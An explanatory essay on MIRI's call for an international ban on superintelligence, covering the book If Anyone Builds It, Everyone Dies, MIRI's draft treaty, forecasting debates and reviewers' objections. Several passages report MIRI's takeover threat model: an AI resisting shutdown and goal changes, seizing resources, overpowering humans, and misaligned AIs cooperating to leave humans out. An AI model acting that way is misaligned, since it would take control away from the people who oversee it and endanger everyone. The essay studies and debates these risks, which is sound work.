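# AI researchers' doubts about near-term superintelligence and MIRI's call for a ban

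## MIRI's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, studies the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In 2025 it called for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the call to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown and Company published on 16 September 2025. It was on the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has worked on the problem since 2001. Soares, formerly of Microsoft and Google, began working on it in 2013 and is now MIRI's president.

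Some researchers and reviewers replied to MIRI that today's AI is a long way from superintelligence and that progress will level off before anyone builds it. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text and then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They have improved LLMs partly by inventing better methods and partly by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters.

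Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most mental work. The leading AI companies say they are trying to build it, and most people who expect superintelligence expect AGI to come first. A timeline is an estimate of when some level of AI will arrive. The better ones include a probability, a span of years and a definition. Soares and Yudkowsky's *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* quotes one industry forecast with all three: "maybe a 50 percent chance" of AGI, as the speaker's company would define it, in the next five to ten years. A stricter definition would have led to a later date, even with the same beliefs about the technology.

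Definitions of superintelligence also vary, even within MIRI. *The Problem*, an essay MIRI first posted in February 2025, defines ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's draft treaty defines it as any AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A treaty inspector can see from that wording what the treaty is for, but it is awkward for a forecaster, who would have to estimate how well humanity could defend itself as well as how fast AI is improving.

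### The thesis and the reasons behind it

The book's central claim is that if any company or group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not exaggerating.

The claim does not cover a superintelligence that researchers built by very different methods after they had learned how such a mind works. Because it is conditional, it also leaves open whether anyone will succeed in building one. Yudkowsky and Soares think success is possible, partly because no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones, but as a discussion of the book in Lawfare points out, they are mainly interested in what happens if engineers succeed.

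*The Problem*, written by MIRI staff, argues that there is no reason for AI to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and an AI that could do AI research might speed up its own improvement. An AI that can finish long and difficult projects must also keep steering towards an outcome when something gets in its way, much as the chess program Stockfish replans after each of its opponent's moves. Developers want that persistence because it is useful, but they cannot reliably choose the outcome. They adjust a network's parameters until its behaviour scores well, and the goals that emerge may only roughly match the ones they intended, just as the human taste for sugar roughly matched nutritional needs until people invented junk food. Whatever its goal, an AI is more likely to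 achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged and controls more resources. Humans are then in the way, or are living on top of material that the AI can use. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against a medieval one. Because no test on a weaker system shows how an AI would behave once it could really take over, developers would have to get its goals right at the first attempt.

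People at MIRI do not always state the conclusion as flatly as the book does. *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not take aggressive action soon. That estimate factors in how likely somebody is to build superintelligence, whereas the book's claim is about what happens if somebody does. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to its draft treaty, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods. David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty, takes the book's title to mean that building such systems now would be "extremely reckless".

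These weaker versions are enough to support the policy. The treaty's drafters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, so a government could reject the book's near-certainty about extinction and still have reason to sign.

### What MIRI asks governments to do

In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only real path forward is to "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time". They write in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". They make no exception for developers with good intentions. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reported that the two men want even Safe Superintelligence,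 a company co-founded by the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever, to shut down.

The plan relies mainly on controlling hardware, because governments can find it. Only a few firms can manufacture advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and they depend on a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A leading model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 such chips running for months, in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city and are visible to satellites. To control ideas, which are harder to police, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to publish certain research or run certain experiments. They assume that most scientists will not break the law.

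In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would promise not to build or seek superintelligence and not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. They would cap the computation used to train a model, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. If a country kept pursuing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

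The halt would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for ending it, but one candidate is years of demonstrated success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The November text is a draft. An earlier version on the book's website, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave authority to a new international agency with a fifteen-seat council. The November version starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI designed both versions for a world whose leaders already accept the danger, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist today.

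The ban would exempt narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023), which also argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI, gives as examples programs that win at Go or recognise images and speech. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a possible exception for systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scher and colleagues name self-driving cars, and MIRI's later summary of the treaty adds medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. People could also keep using existing chatbots, since Soares and Yudkowsky see the danger in future systems rather than in ChatGPT, but developers would have to stop making general-purpose models more capable.

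MIRI's documents are less consistent about what should happen first. *The Problem* calls for an "off switch" as the top immediate priority, meaning the legal and technical capacity to shut down frontier AI projects. Governments would build it before deciding whether to use it. In a note to the earlier draft treaty, however, MIRI advises against smaller steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, because it considers the situation "already clearly out-of-hand". Scher and colleagues include a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building between the two powers. The simplest way to reconcile these positions is that MIRI wants an immediate halt and offers the stages for governments that will not go that far. Still, a government that built the off switch and left it unused would be following *The Problem* but going against the treaty note.

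### Distance, danger and the timing of a ban

Arguments about the book often conflate how far off superintelligence is, whether it would be dangerous, and when a ban should begin. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

MIRI's origins show that a person can think superintelligence is far off and still think it dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in an online *Book Review*, recall the institute's founding message that superintelligent AI "will predictably be developed at some point", that shaping it might be technically hard, and that somebody should start on the problem right away instead of waiting for an emergency. That message gave no date and did not depend on an early one. According to Scher and colleagues, AI could not even hold a conversation five years before they wrote. Yudkowsky had begun work nearly two decades before that.

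Some people think AI is moving fast but doubt that it will be lethal. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described AI's pace of change as exponential in an endorsement for the book, but said he was sceptical that its current course leads to human extinction. He allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and wanted governments to consider guardrails anyway. He did not predict when superintelligence would arrive, so he is only an approximate example of the "near but safe" view. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a 2025 review in the magazine Mindplex, was more optimistic.

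*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, represents the view that superintelligence is too remote to plan for. It argues that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and rejects "fast takeoff", the scenario in which AI passes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The essay therefore sees no need to envisage anything beyond the world it describes, and argues that what comes next will be easier to anticipate if that world arrives. It compares looking further ahead now to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. On that view, a ban today would be premature, whatever one thinks a superintelligence would eventually do.

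People with different beliefs can also support the same policy. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would slow mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful AI and the destabilisation of relations between states, so someone who does not expect an AI takeover might still support a halt. A person who fully accepts the book's thesis might oppose a halt this year because they think there is plenty of time.

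That last combination is coherent because the thesis doesn't include a prediction of when someone will build superintelligence. It applies equally to one built in 2027 or 2090, provided the methods and understanding have not moved on. Time therefore has some bearing on the danger, since researchers with sixty more years may learn enough that the thesis no longer applies.

The claim that superintelligence would kill us supports stopping now only with a further premise about timing. If everyone knew that superintelligence was sixty years away, a government could fully believe Yudkowsky and Soares and still reasonably spend the next decade on alignment research and on getting a treaty ready for signature, without stopping anything yet. One possible premise is that superintelligence is close. MIRI mostly relies on another, that nobody can tell how close it is and the damage from halting too late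 could not be repaired.

The date in that premise is also earlier than the arrival of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because they fear such a system could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. A forecast that superintelligence is decades away therefore weakens the case for an early ban only if it also places automated AI research far in the future, or gives some reason to think progress from there to superintelligence will be slow.

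## MIRI's case for acting without knowing the date

MIRI states that premise most fully in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, an undated essay that quotes remarks from October 2024. MIRI observes that scientists and engineers have been much better at judging whether a technology is possible than at predicting when someone will build it. It then argues that the date of ASI will probably stay uncertain until ASI is imminent or already exists. A government that wants to prevent ASI therefore has to act before it knows how much time is left.

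But five years of reliable warning might be enough for a government to negotiate a treaty, even if it didn't know the exact year superintelligence would arrive. MIRI therefore has to show that even a rough warning is unlikely, and the history of technology alone isn't enough evidence for that.

### Szilard and the Wright brothers

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that he could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, even though he had been the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*).

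Szilard's case shows that somebody can know enough to justify a warning without knowing when the danger will arrive. It gives less support to the idea that feasibility is easier to judge than timing. In 1939 Enrico Fermi said he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* uses the story as an example of a mistaken prediction about timing, but Fermi was wrong about whether a chain reaction was possible at all. A government that had consulted both men in 1939 would have heard contradictory answers, and Szilard seems the obvious one to listen to because we now know he was right.

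The Wright brothers are MIRI's other main example. In a remark to his brother in 1901, Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was another fifty years away. The book's supplement gives his figure as a thousand years and calls the prediction "dejected", so he may have been expressing a bad mood more than making a forecast. In 1903, about two months before the brothers flew, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

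Even someone about to solve a problem can badly misjudge how close he is. That doesn't mean technologies that look distant are usually close. MIRI itself gives the counterexample of fusion power, which has been "twenty years away" for the past fifty years. Yudkowsky also concedes that people who said flight was decades away were often right, because for a long time it was. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before the breakthrough as it does two years before. If he is right, an expert's sense that ASI is remote or close is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

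### Why MIRI expects no clear warning

MIRI's claim that the uncertainty will last comes from Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

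He predicted that there would be signs of AGI approaching, but that people would always be able to argue about them. One reason is that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed people on the leading project, while most experts estimate it from their own knowledge. Another is that researchers judge a problem by how hard it is to solve with current tools, although in machine learning a student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

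Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts that AGI was far off came from any real model of progress. At a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. An unexpected breakthrough on Winograd schemas came a few months later, although it fell short of 80%.

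Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have a list of things that will be impossible in two. That is a little unfair to the panel, because he had asked for the least impressive thing AI would be unable to do, and answering that requires knowing exactly where AI's abilities will end. A doctor who can't name the smallest medical advance that won't happen by next year can still be sure that nobody alive today will reach 200. Even so, the panellists' silence suggests that they had not worked out their view in much detail.

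In 2017, MIRI used uncertainty about timing to argue for starting alignment research early. It now uses the same uncertainty to argue for a treaty that would halt an industry. A danger that may be decades away justifies funding some research much more easily than it justifies a ban, so the older argument must be supplemented by comparing the harms of a ban with the harms of going without one.

The prediction of lasting disagreement has held up well so far. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees a greater than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh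 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting how people would talk. He thought it might become socially acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away, but only "very soon before the end". According to MIRI, in February 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was predicting "AGI-like systems" by around 2030. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. Either the end is very near or prominent people became willing to give short timelines earlier than Yudkowsky expected.

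### Threshold effects

The historical cases are about people misjudging how far off an invention was. MIRI adds that threshold effects might make this impossible to judge even in principle. A threshold effect is a small step in underlying ability that produces a large jump in what a system can do. MIRI's example is that chimpanzees and humans have broadly similar brains and are separated by only a few million years of evolution, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. On MIRI's account, our ancestors happened to cross one or more thresholds that chimpanzees never reached. An observer who measured the brains of both species might not have guessed how much their achievements would differ.

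If AI has thresholds like that, researchers couldn't tell from steady progress on tests how close the next one is. MIRI also thinks the tests are running out. Twenty years ago, researchers could point to Go, translation, image recognition and programming as things AI couldn't do. AI can now do all of them, so the remaining gap is, in MIRI's words, "made mostly of intangibles".

The chimpanzee comparison establishes that thresholds can exist in minds, but not how many lie between today's AI and ASI, or whether engineers will cross one next year or in 2060. It makes short timelines harder to rule out without ruling out long ones.

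MIRI expects automated AI research, in which AI improves itself, to turn into runaway growth past some critical level. It thinks this process could take AI far beyond the human range of ability before returns diminish sharply.

There is now some evidence about the early part of this process. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in late 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%.

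A doubling is a large effect, but the runaway growth that MIRI describes would require the speed-up to keep growing, and nobody knows whether it will. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. Automation could supply far more research talent without more chips to run experiments on, and he thinks self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical".

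METR's report also complicates the claim that there will be no warning. An outside organisation measured a speed-up in AI research, and well-informed people changed their forecasts by several years within weeks. A government that was watching would have seen the signal. MIRI can fairly reply that forecasters still disagree about what the signal means, and that Lifland's new date leaves very little time to negotiate.

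### MIRI's own estimate

MIRI says the date is unknown but offers a guess. It "would not be surprised" if somebody developed ASI in two or five years, and it would be surprised if ASI were still more than twenty years away. MIRI acknowledges that there is no formal method for calculating a year. It extrapolates from the large improvements of the past decade, and from the tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people now devoted to further improvements.

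MIRI doesn't claim to know whether today's LLMs can reach superintelligence. If they can't, it expects the industry to look for another approach. Yudkowsky guesses that developers probably need between zero and two more innovations as significant as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

Estimating how many major innovations ASI still requires doesn't give a date for its arrival. MIRI says that ideas as big as the transformer arrive occasionally, not every year. If ASI requires no more of them, further engineering might be enough. If it requires two, the wait might be five years or thirty, depending on when somebody has the ideas. The estimate also leaves out smaller problems, and a long series of those could take years as well. MIRI's essay acknowledges that self-driving cars were late because engineers had trouble removing rare failures.

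The book's supplement says that "nobody knows right now" whether smarter-than-human AI is imminent or far off. That is compatible with being surprised by a wait of more than twenty years if it means that nobody can name the year. Being surprised implies a low probability, perhaps one in ten, and a person can give a wait that long a low probability while still being very unsure when the AI will arrive.

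But the thin tail needs its own justification, and MIRI's historical argument works against it. If experts can't distinguish a breakthrough that is two years away from one that is fifty years away, it is hard to see why MIRI should be confident that superintelligence isn't thirty years away. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the best forecasters were probably those who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", whether or not a development was close. Someone who took that advice would not be very surprised if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2050.

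Alexander takes near-term AGI seriously, but his forecast is more spread out than MIRI's, with more probability on late dates. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That leaves a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045, even though his definition requires much less than superintelligence.

MIRI could drop the twenty-year ceiling and keep most of its argument. Its case for acting under uncertainty depends on there being a substantial chance that ASI arrives before governments are ready. The ceiling mainly affects how urgent a ban seems compared with other things governments might do.

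Soares has been more definite in 2026. The Brazilian magazine Exame interviewed him in August and reported in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that he does not believe there are decades in which to negotiate. In an interview published on 21 October, he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that "we probably don't have a decade on the clock". Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* reports that he put the chance of that at more than 50%, which IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* describes as his personal estimate.

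Soares was talking about human extinction, which he thinks would follow from superintelligence. He must therefore think it more likely than not that somebody will build a superintelligence within ten years unless governments intervene. That is a stronger claim than "would not be surprised". He can assign that probability while admitting that he does not know the year, but it is harder to present as the cautious refusal to make "hard calls" that the book's supplement describes.

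### The forecasts MIRI cites

The supplement cites Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, as evidence that experts keep underestimating AI. In 2021 the site's users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033.

Those figures probably come from the Metaculus question now called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, open since August 2020. The supplement's word "truly" presumably distinguishes this question from the site's easier one about "weakly general" AI. Later copies extend the series to late 2026.

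| When | Median date | 25% and 75% dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | – | If Anyone Builds It |
| 2022 | 2037 | – | If Anyone Builds It |
| 2023 | 2033 | – | If Anyone Builds It |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027, December 2041 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 | Metaculus |
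| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029, June 2041 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 | Metaculus |

MIRI's three figures end at a convenient point. In June 2026, after a dip, the median was back at its 2023 level. It then fell by more than two years in four months. A claim in the summer that the shortening was over would have been wrong by the autumn.

The full series is a better fit for MIRI's claim that nobody can time ASI than for its claim that fast progress always surprises forecasters. Forecasters who consistently underestimate AI should keep moving their dates earlier, but these forecasters moved theirs later for much of 2025. The revisions also can't show which forecast was right, since the event has not happened and 2049 may still turn out to be the best guess.

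The question itself has problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, points out that the question's definition of AGI has four conditions and includes general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI. The definition leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be people with an unusual interest in AI. The question is about AGI, whereas MIRI's proposed ban concerns superintelligence.

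On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how long superintelligence will take once weakly general AI exists. In October 2026 the median answer was 28 months, and the median date for weakly general AI was September 2027. Adding the two gives roughly January 2030, ten months before the site's forecast for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and different people answer different questions, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on any one of these dates.

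Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* (2017) describes a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that 352 researchers answered. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062, but the date moved to 2139 when the question was about "any occupation". Since occupations consist of tasks, the 77-year difference came mostly from the wording. Yudkowsky cites the same result as an example of what happens when people estimate something they cannot estimate.

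In MIRI's most striking example, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved one in July 2025. Someone who gives 2.3% to many events should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so a single miss is weak evidence, particularly when the people citing it chose it afterwards.

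But 80,000 Hours found another missed forecast. In 2022, AI researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. 80,000 Hours also found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic in the past. It concluded that the forecasts don't settle whether AGI will arrive in the near future. That is enough to support MIRI's claim that a government can't count on having decades, but it gives little support to the twenty-year ceiling.

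### Yudkowsky's own record

Critics have also asked why anyone should trust Yudkowsky on this subject. The best-known version of this complaint comes from the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasting is "at best fairly mixed" and that he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Yudkowsky had once predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and also that his own team would be able to develop AGI before 2010.

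Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how often Yudkowsky has been right. Yudkowsky has claimed that his early judgement of how much AGI would matter has stood up well. That may be true, but someone can be right about a technology's importance and wrong about its date. In both of the failed predictions, Yudkowsky expected something dramatic too soon, and critics suspect him of making the same error again.

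They are therefore a good reason to discount the guess of zero to two innovations, and some reason to discount MIRI's short timelines more generally. They are a much weaker objection to the argument that nobody can predict the date. Yudkowsky's failed forecast of AGI before 2010, like Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years, is a case of someone close to a technology misjudging how long it would take.

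## Reviewers and researchers who think superintelligence is far off

Newspaper and magazine reviews of the book brought up Yudkowsky's old forecasts again. In the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) noted in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He added that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger" and still be right, and that readers should be wary of their own motives because they have every incentive to disbelieve the book. He also wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't represent the scientific consensus".

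That last remark could mean that most scientists expect superintelligence later than MIRI does, that they think it less dangerous, or that they oppose a ban. The book's critics disagreed with it on all of these points, but few based their case on superintelligence being far off, and some of the most careful critics expect AI to improve quickly.

### Doubts that superintelligence is close

Ian Leslie, an author and journalist, expressed doubt about the timing most directly. In the Observer he called the book "a lot of fun" for a work about human extinction, but he was not convinced that superintelligence as the book describes it is imminent, or that it would be likely to end humanity if it emerged.

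Only the first of those doubts is about time, and it is modest, because someone can be unconvinced that superintelligence is imminent without believing that it is decades away. MIRI doesn't claim to know that it is imminent either, but the two sides differ over who needs to produce evidence. A reader who shares Leslie's doubt might want some sign that superintelligence is near before supporting drastic measures, whereas MIRI wants proof that it is far away before anyone carries on building.

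Jacob Aron, a journalist at New Scientist, found the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". He wanted to "consign superintelligent AI to science fiction, where it belongs" and work on problems such as climate change instead. He also thought the proposed policies were "basically nonsense". Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would have governments bomb unregistered data centres even if that risked nuclear war.

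Aron compared the book's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward or punishment should decide how a person lives. The comparison is fair only if the chance of disaster is tiny. MIRI's treaty drafters base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, and people routinely take expensive precautions against much smaller risks. So Aron needs a reason to think the probability is very low. Calling superintelligence science fiction isn't such a reason, because many things in old science fiction ended up happening and many didn't.

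The science writer Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* criticizes Silicon Valley's ideas of the future, wrote in the Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares are earnest, unlike many people who make predictions about AI, but "just wrong". He said they "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf lists highlights from a conversation with Becker about their complaints with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Karpf says the basic problem is that the book never properly defines intelligence.

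If nobody can say what intelligence is, it is as hard to say that superintelligence is far off as that it is near. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by defining superintelligence by what it can do. An observer could test a machine on a list of mental tasks without a theory of intelligence, although people would disagree about which tasks belong on the list.

Of the book's reviewers named here, only Gary Marcus has a background in AI research. He is a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies, and he has argued for years that LLMs are the wrong kind of system for general intelligence. He wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that "things are worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short note to his subscribers, he wrote, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He placed the truth between the views of the physicist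 Max Tegmark, who had called the book the most important of the decade, and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology.

Marcus's verdict is about how worried people should be. People who think superintelligence is distant often cite his technical criticism of LLMs, which is a reason to expect a longer wait. But that criticism doesn't imply that he thinks there is nothing to worry about, since someone could believe that LLMs will never become superintelligent and still fear whatever replaces them.

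Other sceptics have looked for psychological reasons why people believe that superintelligence is close. Cal Newport, a computer scientist better known for his books on work and technology, wrote *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* in response to Yudkowsky's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He argues that the rationalists, the online community that formed around writers such as Yudkowsky, had spent so long thinking about rogue AI that when anything suddenly seemed possible, they took this as proof that they had been right. In his experience, people with an "evangelical conviction" that superintelligence is imminent become dismissive or angry when questioned.

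Some people may fit that description. That would be a good reason not to treat their confidence as evidence, but it has no bearing on how quickly AI is improving. Shariatmadari's warning about motivated reasoning can also apply to the sceptics, who would much prefer the book to be wrong.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives a more direct denial, in reply to Andrea Miotti, another campaigner who had called for a treaty banning superintelligence. It says no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea that AI "is approaching and may soon exceed human intelligence". The essay still calls for independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems. Much of its argument is about the benefits of AI. For example, a malicious person could use AI to design a deadly virus, but scientists could use the same AI to develop a vaccine quickly,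 or even a universal vaccine against all such threats.

There is some tension between those two parts of the essay. If AI is nowhere near exceeding human intelligence, it is less clear why halting work on superintelligence would deprive the world of a universal vaccine. The vaccine might come from narrow AI, which MIRI would allow. It might also come from general-purpose systems more capable than today's but still well short of superintelligence. In that case the essay has a real objection to how much MIRI's ban would cover, however far off superintelligence is.

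Prosenjit Datta, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Indian newspaper Business Standard in January 2026, thought AI was still not intelligent in the human sense. But he considered fears about it "not misplaced" because it might soon become more intelligent. He gave the example of AI programs that could not draw hands properly a few years earlier and had since improved dramatically.

### Reviewers who expect fast progress

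Journalist Timothy B. Lee's review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, divides the book's case into three claims: people are on a path to superhuman AI, such AI will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power well. Lee says that critics outside the AI industry mostly attack the first claim because they think superintelligence is too far away to worry about, and he thinks they are "too complacent". He doesn't know when AI will surpass human intelligence, but he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should start taking these questions seriously.

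Lee's own doubts are about how powerful a superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design living things for its own purposes. But they also argue that evolution is so complicated that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail. Lee thinks the second claim undermines the first. If living things are that unpredictable, a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

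Lee also thinks chess, which the book often uses as a comparison, is misleading. Chess players can see the whole board and start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. A person losing to a chess program can also run a second copy of the program and follow its advice. Lee expects that people could similarly use other AIs to defend themselves against a superhuman one, because he thinks the first such system will be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people and that rival companies will match it within months.

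Kraus (2025) presents both objections alongside similar criticisms of his own in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares answer both objections in their book's online supplement. On experiments, they say that a superintelligence would use advanced simulations, get more out of existing data, design its technology with large margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. On help from other AIs, they say that people wouldn't know how to steer those systems either, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

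The answer about experiments is plausible, but it leaves open how much time the superintelligence would save. Jakub Kraus, a journalist who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, agrees the speed-up could be very large. He still thinks inventing microscopic self-replicating factories might be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

Lee's answer about other AIs is a bigger problem for him, because he accepts the book's argument that people won't be able to design AI that predictably follows instructions or prioritises human values. If that argument is right, it is hard to see why the AIs on our side would be reliable in a conflict. Lee points out that developers can already change a model's behaviour through instructions and extra training, and he expects that to continue. He may be correct, but this is a fairly optimistic view of alignment and conflicts with the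 argument he has accepted.

Kraus does not forecast when superintelligence will arrive. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because people disagree about what it means, and so spend little time on how quickly it might appear. He thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

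On alignment, Kraus objects to comparing AI training to evolution, because nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop training an AI, test it and make changes. He also thinks AI might help with alignment research. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover the necessary techniques itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls that claim rather bold and finds it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

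He is still concerned about the future. He writes that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Kraus's and Lee's criticisms would apply just as much if someone were going to build superintelligence next year, so anyone who cites them as evidence that it is far off has misread them.

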